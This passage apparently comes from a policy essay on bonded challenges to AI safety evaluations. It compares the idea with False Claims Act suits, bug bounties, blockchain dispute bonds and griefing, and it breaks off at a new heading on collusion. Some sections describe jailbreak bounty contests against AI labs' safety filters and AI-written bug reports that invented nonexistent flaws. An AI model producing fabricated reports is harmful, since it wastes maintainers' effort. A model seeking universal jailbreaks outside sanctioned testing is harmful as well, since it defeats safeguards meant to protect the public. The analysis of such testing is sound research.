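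The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, overturned the decision on September 1, 2026. It reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator handles one case and receives at most one payment. But it sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether the suits violate the president's executive power or the duty to take care that the laws are executed. The defendants had until October 16 to request a rehearing and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court, according to Sievert, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Tick Tock*. No report of either filing seems to have appeared by early December.

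Other courts are considering the same arguments. The Supreme Court declined on May 18 to take up the question in a different case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged it to strike down the provisions. In the Janssen appeal, which also raises the issue, the appeals court heard arguments in March and then sent the parties to a mediator. Two judges on the Fifth Circuit, the court that ruled against Jackson, wrote in 2025 of constitutional flaws or possible problems in qui tam suits, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. Relators can keep filing suits for now.

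A bond set up by contract would avoid most of this dispute, because a challenger would be claiming a promised reward, not exercising government power. The dispute would return if Congress let private challengers sue for public penalties over false AI attestations. Giving the government more control over those suits would help resolve it, but would also make it easier for an agency to end a challenge to a model it had approved or bought.

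### Insiders, honest mistakes and public money

Relators typically learn about a fraud through their jobs. Jackson saw the trial sites she managed, and Markus knew how Aerojet Rocketdyne's systems worked. They didn't have to spend $40,000 to find out whether there was anything to report, so the verifier's dilemma hardly affects them. The act's success with insiders is therefore weak evidence that a similar reward would attract outsiders.

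The act also shows a gap in the proposed scheme, which admits only outside challengers and so excludes the people most likely to know that an evaluator skipped a test or that a developer supplied misleading logs. The scheme could give employees a separate, confidential way to file, with a reward and protection against retaliation. It would also need a rule like the act's reduced share, or an employee could deliberately add an error to an evaluation and then report it for the reward.

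The act also requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An evaluator who signed without running the tests might meet that standard, but one who used a flawed answer key in good faith would not. Most known errors in AI evaluations look like honest mistakes. A bond can cover these because the challenger has to prove only that the attestation was wrong. Graded penalties would again require deciding what the evaluator knew, which is one of the reasons suits under the act are slow and expensive.

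Finally, a relator's reward normally comes out of money that the government recovers. If no federal agency paid for a model, a false statement about it would produce no recovery, even if the model harmed many people. The bond funds rewards in those cases. But it doesn't grow with the damage, so a relator who exposes a large fraud can earn far more than a challenger who exposes an equally harmful evaluation.

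The act also gives relators much more time to sue, generally six years from the violation and sometimes up to ten, while an AI challenger would have 60 days. Markus's case took about seven years from filing to settlement. A developer could have released and retired many models in that time, so the act may suit deliberate fraud that comes to light after the evaluator has taken its bond back.

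## What bug bounties show about paying for flaws

Bug bounties pay outsiders who have to look for flaws, so they are better evidence than the False Claims Act of how challengers would behave. Software companies have run these programs long enough to show what they get by offering larger rewards. Since 2023, the programs have also shown what happens when AI lets people write reports with almost no effort.

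### From report to reward

A company that runs a bounty publishes its scope (the systems and kinds of flaw that qualify) and a table of rewards that rise with severity. A hunter who finds a flaw reports it privately. Reviewers then check whether the flaw is real, in scope and serious, a step called triage. If it is, the company fixes the flaw and pays the hunter. On HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms, reviewers mark a valid report "resolved" and close the rest as "informative" (useful but needing no action), "not applicable", "duplicate" or "spam" (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *From Reviewers' Lens*). If two hunters find the same flaw, usually only the first to report it is paid.

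The company funds the prize, writes the rules and judges the reports. Unlike an evaluator with a bond, it hasn't staked money on a claim that its product is free of flaws. In March 2022 a bug hunter showed that a malicious server could trap curl, a free program for transferring data, in an endless loop. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, ruled that this was an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw, and the hunter disagreed. Stenberg explains in *The pressure* and related posts that curl publishes rejected reports so that outsiders can question such decisions. But curl's own security team decided which reports qualified for a reward.

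The sender's reputation can also affect the ruling on a report. Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and compared nearly identical pairs that had different outcomes. Hunters with better reputations tended to win the borderline cases. The sample isn't typical, since reviewers had accepted 86% of its reports and most programs accept a much smaller share. Still, an AI scheme could easily avoid the problem by hiding challengers' names from the adjudicator.

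### What a larger reward buys

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied more than 50,000 valid reports made to HackerOne programs between 2014 and 2020. They estimated that a 10% increase in rewards brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Many hunters apparently wanted experience, reputation or the satisfaction of helping. The true response may be larger, because the data did not include the severity of each flaw. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a cheap bounty.

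Google's experience suggests that the best bug hunters respond more to money than other hunters do. In July 2024 it raised the top prize in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the flaws reported before and after. The total rose by 37%, or about 13 more flaws a month, though they could not show that the higher rewards caused this increase. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. For flaws of high or critical severity, the average payment more than tripled, but the number reported rose by only 55%.

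The number of new hunters joining each month barely changed. A few of the newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets. The evidence of an increase is strongest for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, but that increase was only about three a month. Some of the new talent may also have come from other companies' programs, which could have lost out as a result.

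The HackerOne data suggest that some people would check attestations even when it doesn't pay, and that a larger reward would attract few more of them. It should matter more to the specialists who find difficult errors. Neither study covers rewards near the $500,000 in the running example. The median program in Sridhar and Ng's data paid about $367 per flaw.

According to a figure cited by Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of hackers on HackerOne submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. Reports of flaws in AI evaluations would probably be just as concentrated among a few people, so losing a handful of specialists could sharply reduce the share of flaws found.

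### Why hunters move on

The easiest flaws go first. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, analyzed 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to

1 / t^0.4

where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program finds about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many after a year. Sridhar and Ng found a similar decline. Programs older than three quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than programs younger than three quarters of them, and the median program received only four.

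If challenges followed Maillart and colleagues' curve, a 60-day challenge period would catch about a third of the errors that a full year would. This supports leaving part of the bond at risk for longer. But challenges could decline faster than on that curve, because an attestation covers one fixed version of a model, while software keeps changing and gives bug hunters new flaws to find.

Rewards rose as programs aged, but not fast enough to make up for the lower chance of finding anything. Hunters therefore did better by spreading their work across many programs. Maillart and colleagues also found that each new launch drew reports away from existing programs, but Sridhar and Ng found no significant such effect in their larger data set. They also noted that causation could run the other way, since companies may be more likely to start a bounty when existing ones are doing well.

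Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of bug hunters slightly more than doubled the flaws found, though each hunter could find only a limited number in any one bounty program. Programs with more flaws may attract more hunters, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding hunters. An AI scheme has more reason to attract a crowd than a blockchain rollup does, because people testing an AI model can each try something different, while a rollup's checkers all repeat the same computation.

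### Rewards scaled to the money at risk

Crypto projects offer far larger bounties because one flaw can let a thief take everything a program holds. Immunefi, a platform for crypto bounties, recommends paying 10% of the money at risk for a critical flaw, usually up to a cap. In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Later that month a researcher known as satya0x reported a different flaw that could have locked up users' money. Wormhole paid the researcher $10 million.

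A crypto bounty has to compete with the money someone could steal by exploiting the flaw, as the attack on Euler showed. Someone who discovers that a model's refusal rate is 97% instead of 99% has nothing comparable to steal, so the reward mainly has to pay for the work. A method for making the model answer any dangerous request would be more tempting to sell or misuse.

An AI scheme could not easily copy the 10% rule either, because an attestation has no account balance and the developer would have a reason to dispute any estimate of how much it gained from a false pass.

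### How AI changed the reports

Curl runs in phones, cars and game consoles, and Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. Its bug bounty began in April 2019 and paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,200 each. For most of that time, more than 15% of reports described real security flaws. Bad reports were usually easy to spot.

Stenberg says that changed in December 2023, when a report claimed that curl could write data past the end of a block of memory. The report was well written, proposed a fix and came from an account with a decent reputation. Stenberg read the code three times and found no such flaw. He asked the hunter where the error was, received more invented details and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that an AI model had written the replies.

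In 2025 the share of reports to curl that were confirmed fell below 5%. Stenberg added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Other programs then cut back too. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused in March. On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027.

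Companies had long known that opening a program to everyone attracts poor reports. Sridhar and Ng note that public programs on HackerOne drew 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. When HackerOne last published the figure, 79% of programs were private. A bonded evaluation that anyone may challenge would resemble a public program with a prize hundreds of times larger than most bounties.

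### What happened after curl stopped paying

The flood of reports subsided in February, when curl no longer paid rewards and took reports on a different website. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1 because the other site lacked features it needed, but it still paid no rewards. The number of reports then rose to a record.

| Period | Reward | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
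|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell sharply | Not published |
| March to May 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% as of April |

Reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, and the share confirmed was at least three times as high, so real flaws were arriving at least six times as fast. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

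The return of good reports doesn't prove that ending the reward helped, because AI tools got much better at the same time. The reward may not fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne found that report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, while curl's soared. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the problem. In October, Google was still paying and still receiving mostly invalid reports, which fits his view, but its program may differ from curl's in other ways.

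Curl's experience shows that outsiders can supply many valid reports without a reward once AI has made flaws easy to find. Some hunters want credit for a discovery, and AI companies also have reasons to look for flaws. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanning service to find one that might have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl rated it high severity and brought forward its next release to October 14. AI developers may be less eager to publicize errors in evaluations of their own models, though they might gladly test evaluations of a rival's models.

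### When good reports are the problem

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. Each report needed someone to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix and find when the flaw first appeared. In June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the maintainers would take July off from security reports. Customers with paid support contracts could still report problems.

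In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the month-long break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. One report reached his private email during the break, and he ignored it. If a bonded scheme's adjudicators stopped accepting disputes for a month during a 60-day challenge period, some false attestations would become final unless the rules paused the period.

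Curl has also raised its standard for counting a minor flaw as a security flaw, and on October 26 it began asking hunters to report less serious flaws in public so that more people could help assess them. Shortly afterward, Anthropic's scanning service sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed the other 4. He partly attributes the low confirmation rate to the stricter standard.

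An overworked product owner can reasonably raise its standards this way, but in a bonded dispute it would be unfair to change the standard after the evaluator has signed. The 36 ordinary bugs also show that many AI findings may be true but too minor to matter, which is another reason to require 19 failures before a confirmatory run.

Automated triage may not solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to sort HackerOne reports into valid and invalid, and it accepted about 72% of the invalid ones. Newer models may do better, but many of GPT-5's mistakes came from reports that looked convincing but fell outside the program's scope, or that contained too little text to judge.

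### What stricter rules cost

Bounty platforms have responded to the flood of reports by making them harder to submit. Bugcrowd, whose queue grew by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires a working demonstration of every flaw. A few programs have tried requiring deposits or have blocked newcomers entirely.

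*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models honest researchers and attackers racing to find the same flaws. Stricter rules for submitting reports make participation more expensive for researchers but don't affect attackers, who never submit any. In the main example, the rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to review, the product owner's total costs rise by 9%, mostly because attackers reach more flaws first. As reviewing becomes more expensive, the rules save more on review, eventually enough to offset the added losses.

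That point comes later for companies that would lose more from a breach, so the rules hurt most where security matters most. Oyama and colleagues also find that if the owner can keep adjusting its reward, stricter rules never help at the values they use, because the owner can reduce the number of reports by paying less. They assume the number of reports rises in proportion to researchers' effort. If many reports instead came from people who barely search, the case for strict rules would be stronger.

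Demanding proof can also exclude valid reports. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed some of its reports without payment because it had not shown that the keys worked. Testing the keys would have meant attacking a live system. A challenger who finds that a model gives dangerous biological advice would face the same problem if an adjudicator insisted on proof that the advice works. The adjudicator should instead decide the dispute by whether the model answered, and have an expert judge the answer's content in private.

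### The AI developers' own bounties

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay people who report some kinds of failures in their AI systems. A 2026 forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares their terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | AI agents causing material harm; separately, a jailbreak for five dangerous biology questions | A new jailbreak that works across a fixed set of dangerous biology questions | AI products taking harmful actions or leaking private data |
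| Top prize | $25,000 for the biology jailbreak | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Not covered | Disallowed content, outside the biology program | Ordinary software flaws, which have a separate program | Jailbreaks, disallowed content and false statements |
| Secrecy | Confidentiality agreement for the biology program | Confidentiality agreement | None mentioned |

The biology programs at OpenAI and Anthropic admit only selected people with relevant experience. OpenAI's covers one model in one product and runs for about three months.

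These programs wouldn't pay for the challenge in the running example. A challenger who shows that a model answered 20 of 1,000 plainly worded dangerous requests has disproved the 99% claim, but has found neither a jailbreak nor an agent causing harm. The largest prize in the table is also less than the $40,000 the challenge would cost.

OpenAI's general safety program requires a failure to be reproducible at least half the time. The forum post calls this far too strict, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A prompt that works one time in five would not qualify, but someone who tried it ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule does spare reviewers from investigating flukes.

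OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that the systems are already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether bounty hunters found little, never heard of the program, or lost disputes over what it covers.

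Anthropic built filters meant to block dangerous questions about chemical weapons. In a private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online for a week in an open contest. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels and shared $55,000, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The prototype had refused many harmless questions, so the two versions weren't equally hard to break. Even so, the private result alone would have been a poor guide to how well the revised version would hold up.

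Confidentiality agreements make sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but they can leave customers and regulators unaware that a safeguard has failed. In a bonded scheme, the adjudicator would have to publish at least the ruling, even if the winning prompts stayed secret.

### Paying for errors in research and test questions

A few programs pay people to find errors in published findings, a task closer to challenging an evaluation than finding software flaws is. ERROR, a program that psychologists at the University of Bern launched in 2024, has 250,000 Swiss francs to check about 100 influential papers over four years. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for examining a paper's data and code, and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are. Authors have to agree to the review, and they receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer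 finds only minor errors or none. An early review of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel found only minor errors.

ERROR pays for the review itself, so reviewers have a reason to check a paper that is probably right. This avoids the verifier's dilemma. ERROR also rewards authors for being right and doesn't fine them for being wrong, which makes volunteering more attractive, but authors who suspect a serious mistake can still refuse. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only evaluations that are open to challenge.

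Bounties for errors in AI test questions have a weaker record. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 expert-level questions, in January 2025. Their bug bounty for faulty questions closed that March, and they reduced the set to 2,500. In July FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organizers' follow-up found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health.

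Epoch AI's error bounty for FrontierMath also missed many faults, but most of FrontierMath's problems were secret. Humanity's Last Exam had published its questions and answers, so secrecy can't explain what its bounty missed. A specialist may need hours to find an error in a specialist question, and bounty hunters can choose to check only the easy questions. FutureHouse instead worked through a whole category of the exam's questions, using an AI agent to search the scientific literature and human experts to check a sample of the agent's findings. Random re-examination of AI evaluations could cover their test items in the same way.

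## Challenges made to harm, and the deposits meant to stop them

People who send careless bug reports usually hope for a reward. But someone could also file a dispute expecting to lose it, because the dispute itself hurts the other side. Video-game players call this griefing, and blockchain designers measure it with a ratio:

griefing ratio = harm done to others / cost to the attacker

In *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (2023), William George of Kleros, a service that settles disputes on blockchains, describes a player who gives up $1 to stop another from receiving $2. The griefing factor is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's, which here is 2. Designers can calculate it without knowing why anyone would attack. If it is low, an attacker needs a large outside reward to make the attack worthwhile.

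In the running example, a baseless challenge costs the challenger the $10,000 deposit and costs the evaluator $60,000 to answer, so the ratio of harm to deposit is 6. If the developer also has to delay a release for four weeks until the dispute ends, and loses $500,000 in sales each week, the harm rises to $2,060,000 and the ratio to 206.

George describes a similar attack on public lists kept on blockchains. Someone proposes an entry and posts a deposit, and anyone may challenge the entry by posting a deposit of their own. Settling the challenge takes time, so an attacker can sacrifice a deposit to keep an entry off the list for a while. An attacker can also prolong some disputes by appealing and losing the fee, so a scheme for challenging AI safety evaluations would need deposits for appeals as well as for challenges.

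### Who would do it

A rival developer has the clearest motive. If delaying a competitor's model by a month is worth $1 million to it, it still gains after losing a $10,000 deposit. An opponent of the release, such as a campaigner who thinks the model is dangerous whatever the test showed, might also pay $10,000 for a delay or publicity. George adds that blockchain communities include "trolls" who will accept small losses to annoy others.

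Someone who files baseless challenges in bulk is looking for settlements. An evaluator facing a $60,000 defense saves money by paying the filer $30,000 to withdraw. If the filer also gets the deposit back on withdrawing, filing in bulk is profitable as long as more than a quarter of evaluators pay. Requiring the adjudicator to approve every withdrawal, like the consent rule in the False Claims Act, would make such settlements harder.

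### How Arbitrum prices an attack

Delay is a serious harm on a rollup too. Arbitrum estimated what an extra week would cost if everyone wanted to withdraw at once. At a return of 5% a year on the $3.4 billion at stake in October 2024, users would lose

$3.4 billion × 0.05 / 52 ≈ $3.27 million

The 3,600-ether bond for posting a result was worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used, so an attacker who forfeits it to delay everyone for a week does only about 35 cents of harm per dollar lost. An AI scheme could not easily require a deposit this large in proportion to the harm, because covering the delay in the example above would take more than $2 million, and a successful challenger wins only $500,000.

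Taking a dispute to finer levels of detail requires smaller bonds of 555 and 79 ether. Arbitrum first proposed bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ether, then removed one level and cut the total by about 43%. The bonds are meant to make attackers spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even when Ethereum's fees are extremely high. In the running example, the evaluator spends $6 for every dollar the attacker loses, which is nearly the reverse.

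A higher ratio would protect defenders better, but the bonds would grow very quickly. An attacker who posts ten bonds at one level can force the defenders to post ten at the next level down without posting any there. Each bond therefore has to be ten times the size of the one below it if the attacker is always to pay ten times as much as the defenders. Arbitrum's bonds of 79, 555 and 3,600 ether roughly follow this pattern, growing about 7 times at the first step and 6.5 times at the second. For a ratio of 1,000, even a one-ether bond at the bottom would mean 1,000 ether in the middle and a million at the top. Honest parties would also have to post the top bond, and Arbitrum, which gives the same figure of a million ether, then worth $2.56 billion, calls it unreasonable.

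Most individuals cannot afford even the current bonds. The Arbitrum Foundation asked the project's treasury for 4,234 ether, or about $10.8 million at the same price, so that a single honest party could post results and fight one dispute.

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, object that bonds of this size shut out independent challengers, and that an attacker with about 6.5 times the defenders' money could still exhaust them. Their design, for Cartesi, uses small bonds. It sorts rival claims into small groups that compete internally, so false claims can eliminate one another and the honest side fights only a few matches at a time. The smaller bonds can mean longer waits, since disputes take two to five challenge periods, compared with at most two under BoLD.

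An AI scheme could group challenges similarly. If ten people file baseless challenges to one attestation and the evaluator answers each separately, the evaluator spends $600,000 and the attackers lose $100,000. If one confirmatory run settles all ten, the evaluator might spend little more than $60,000, which would lower the griefing ratio from 6 to about 0.6.

Making disputes cheaper also helps. *Fraud Proof Protocols*, on Arbitrum's research forum, estimates that the honest side could complete one dispute for about 1.3 ether in fees under a simpler version of BoLD, which would have a single level and settle the final step with a mathematical proof. If AI agents cut an evaluator's cost of answering a challenge from $60,000 to $6,000, the griefing ratio would again fall to 0.6, without a larger deposit.

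### Running out the clock

An attacker can also try to stop the honest side from answering in time. A different party usually chooses the contents of each Ethereum block. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an attacker who bribes these parties to leave out the defender's moves.

The defender has a large advantage because it needs only a few successful moves, while the attacker has to block nearly all the others. A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes the honest side at most about 60 moves. The defender's best strategy is to offer the same fee for every move. The attacker can then win only if

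A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

where A is the attacker's budget, D the defender's, T the number of blocks and N the number of moves the defender needs. With these figures, the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's money. Berger and colleagues suppose that the attacker would spend up to $10 billion, roughly what it could steal. The defender then needs about $12 million.

That amount falls to $5.6 million if 2% of blocks come from parties who include the transactions with the highest fees, because the attacker then has to outbid the defender for the whole block. It falls below $1 million if about 20 parties can add transactions to each block, a change that Ethereum's developers have considered. By the basic formula, cutting the challenge period to one day would raise the amount to about $84 million. A longer period therefore lowers the amount as well as giving the defender more time, because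 the attacker has to keep paying.

A developer can obstruct a challenge to an AI evaluation by suspending the challenger's account, and this may cost it nothing, however long the suspension lasts. A longer challenge period therefore helps much less than it would if each day of obstruction cost the developer money. The rules should instead pause the challenge period while a challenger can't access the model.

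But a challenger might then pretend to have no access to prolong the dispute. George cites a result by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, about this kind of case. When nobody can tell which side is at fault, the rules have to treat both possibilities alike, so at least one side can do a dollar of harm for every dollar it loses. If a developer who blocks a challenger loses $2 for each $1 of harm, then a challenger who fakes the block does $2 of harm for each $1 lost. A neutral record of every access request and reply would help the adjudicator tell a real block from a faked one.

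### Which challengers a deposit deters

*Noise Reduction* (Casey and Niblett, 2014) explains how costs can separate strong cases from weak ones. It models employees who might report a fraud that carries $20 million in damages. Reporting costs an employee $250,000, mostly through harm to their career. An employee with proof is certain to win, while one who has heard a rumor has a 10% chance.

If damages are $20 million, a reward of 1% attracts nobody, because even a certain win brings only $200,000. At 10%, proof is worth $2 million and a rumor is worth $200,000 on average, so only employees with proof come forward. At 25%, a rumor is worth $500,000, so employees with only a rumor report too. If the agency can't tell the reports apart and has time to investigate only some of them, it catches fewer frauds than it would with the 10% reward. Casey and Niblett cite Harry Markopolos, who warned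 the US Securities and Exchange Commission over nine years that the financier Bernard Madoff's results were mathematically impossible. The commission was receiving far more tips than it could investigate.

A cost that only losers pay filters better than a fee that everyone pays, because people with strong cases rarely pay it. Applied to the running example, the model gives the weakest case worth filing. A challenger who already has evidence will file if the chance of winning is at least

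(d + s) / (αB + s)

where d is the cost of carrying the dispute through, s the deposit and αB the reward. If d is $15,000, a $10,000 deposit deters only challengers with less than a 5% chance of winning.

A larger deposit discourages weaker cases, but it also discourages honest challengers if the adjudicator is unreliable. The last two columns of the table show how often attestations must be wrong for checking them to be profitable, assuming a challenge still costs $40,000 in total.

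| Deposit | Griefing ratio without delay | Weakest case worth filing | Break-even error rate if the adjudicator rejects 20% of valid challenges | The same, if it rejects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 6 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| $60,000 | 1 | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 0.6 | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| $500,000 | 0.12 | 52% | 13% | Checking never pays |

On these figures, a $10,000 deposit is too low. Raising it to $60,000 lowers the griefing ratio to 1 and makes little difference to an honest challenger unless the adjudicator is very bad. Blind challenges would then be profitable only if the adjudicator upheld more than about 11% of them, compared with 2% at $10,000. A $500,000 deposit is too high, because even a challenger with sound evidence would stop filing once the adjudicator rejected about half of valid challenges.

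The calculation is about averages, but people differ in how much they can afford to lose. Many independent researchers would not risk $60,000 even at good odds. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that such costs can deter people with strong cases who dislike risk or can't predict how a court will rule.

The filter also depends on challengers knowing how strong their own cases are. Casey and Niblett contrast whistleblowers with lawyers who sue on behalf of shareholders, mostly after reading the same news reports. These lawyers file many suits in the hope that one will pay off, and raising costs and rewards together doesn't increase the share of strong cases. People who file many challenges to safety evaluations without testing anything would behave in much the same way.

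Deposits also don't work well against griefers. A rival or an opponent of a release delays it by filing a challenge, even if the challenge fails, so a deposit deters them only if it exceeds what the delay is worth to them.

### What bounty programs charge

Casey and Niblett predicted in 2014 that Facebook's bug bounty would draw too many reports because filing one was free. Some programs have since begun to charge. Cantina, a platform that runs bounties for crypto projects, lets each project require a deposit and gives $100 as an example. According to Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, hunters get the deposit back if their report is honest but mistaken. They lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, repeated abuse, or deliberately exaggerating a flaw's severity.

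The Ethereum Foundation charges a fee instead. A hunter has to destroy a small amount of ether before sending a report, and gets no refund even if the report is valid. Rewards go up to $2,000 for a minor flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one, so the fee hardly matters to someone with a serious finding. Even with the fee, the foundation warns on its submission form that replies are slow because of a large increase in reports. There seem to be no published figures on whether either charge has improved the quality of reports.

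In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, argues that people should pay a deposit when they submit a bug report. He says a plausible report used to take more work to write than to check. AI has reversed this, so it now makes sense for people to send reports with a 1% chance of being right, while the company has to do all the work of checking them. He thinks even a $100 deposit would make a huge difference, with refunds for anyone who was sincere.

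The deposit would have to rise with the reward. A challenge with a 1% chance of winning $5,000 is worth $50 on average, so the risk of losing a $100 deposit would discourage it. With the $500,000 reward in the running example, the same 1% chance is worth $5,000, and a $100 deposit would be too small to discourage the challenge.

Daniel Stenberg considered a refundable fee for reports to curl in 2025 and decided against it. He expected it to slow bad reports, but thought it would be hostile in a project meant to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the payments. His objection is weaker for a scheme that already holds million-dollar bonds, but an AI scheme also needs unpaid researchers and students to take part.

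Cohen concedes that swindlers could set up fake bounties, collect the charges and never pay a reward. Casey and Niblett raise a similar concern about regulators, which might find it easier to keep a whistleblower's bond than to investigate the tip. The Ethereum Foundation removes that temptation by destroying the money, and a reader of Cohen's post suggested giving it to charity instead. In a bonded evaluation, the adjudicator should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would profit from rejecting challenges.

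### Evidence, reputation and shared costs

An evidence requirement filters challenges without favoring the rich. The Ethereum Foundation discards most reports that don't include a working demonstration on a small test network. It doesn't accept a test of one piece of code in isolation, because the rest of the system might block the attack. But demonstrations also take time to check, and the same reader of Cohen's post had found AI-generated ones hard to follow.

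Evidence about a refusal rate is easier to check. The challenger would submit the 1,000 prompts and answers, and the adjudicator could rerun the 19 reported failures before asking the evaluator to respond. A challenger who invented the failures would lose the deposit and do the evaluator almost no harm. A challenger could still keep testing a true claim until a batch of 1,000 prompts happened to contain 19 failures, but that would take about 140 batches on average.

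A record of good reports can replace a deposit for experienced challengers. Sherlock pays only people who have found at least two valid flaws and whose reports are valid more than 20% of the time, according to the reader's comment on Cohen's post. Used alone, such a rule keeps newcomers from earning anything and doesn't stop a griefer who doesn't care about the payment. A scheme could charge newcomers the full deposit and reduce it after each successful challenge. A banned challenger can return under another name, as curl's reporters did, but would have to pay the full deposit again.

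Several people could also share a deposit. Sixty people who each put in $1,000 could cover $60,000, and each would receive about $8,300 of a $500,000 reward. They would want to see the evidence before contributing, and any of them might then take it and file alone. To prevent this, the challenger could give the adjudicator a fingerprint of the evidence before showing it to them, which would prove who had it first.

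Refunds can be difficult to divide. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, the program can determine which result won but not which of the smaller dispute bonds came from honest parties, so it needs another way to return them. Arbitrum also pays defenders only 1% of the money it confiscates, because a larger reward might lead them to waste resources racing to make each move first.

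Under a loser-pays rule, an unsuccessful challenger would cover the evaluator's $60,000 defense, so the evaluator would lose only time. But an evaluator could run up its legal bill to frighten challengers, and an anonymous challenger might disappear without paying. A fixed $60,000 deposit that goes to the evaluator when a challenge fails would solve both problems. Losing all of it would be harsh on a challenger who made a reasonable mistake, so the adjudicator could return most of the deposit in such cases and take the whole sum only for bad faith.

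### Letting a release go ahead

None of these measures does much about delay, which accounts for $2 million of the $2.06 million in harm in the earlier example. The simplest remedy is to allow provisional release and continue the dispute after the launch. The griefing ratio then falls from 206 to 6, or to 1 with a $60,000 deposit. A rival also can no longer gain a month's lead by filing a challenge.

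Arbitrum can't let a withdrawal go ahead while a challenge is pending, because nobody could recover the money if it left because of a false result. But the rules for an AI evaluation could let a model's release continue until a confirmatory run supports the challenge, unless the adjudicator sees an immediate danger. If the challenge concerns help with biological weapons, a regulator might reasonably prefer to stop the release at once and accept that some challengers will abuse the rule.

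Malicious challenges would do the most harm to a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because it can't release them provisionally. The adjudicator could limit the harm by checking the challenger's evidence within a few days and dismissing baseless challenges before they delay the release.

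## Secret deals between evaluators, developers and challengers

In a secret deal, people who are supposed to check one another cooperate instead and split the proceeds. English lawmakers faced this problem more than five centuries ago, when anyone could sue over certain offenses and share the penalty with the king. A statute from Henry VII's reign (1488–89), printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), describes how offenders had friends sue them and end the case on friendly terms, which barred honest people from suing over the same offense. If an honest suit had already begun, the offender stalled it while a friend filed and finished a second suit.

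### An ally who challenges first

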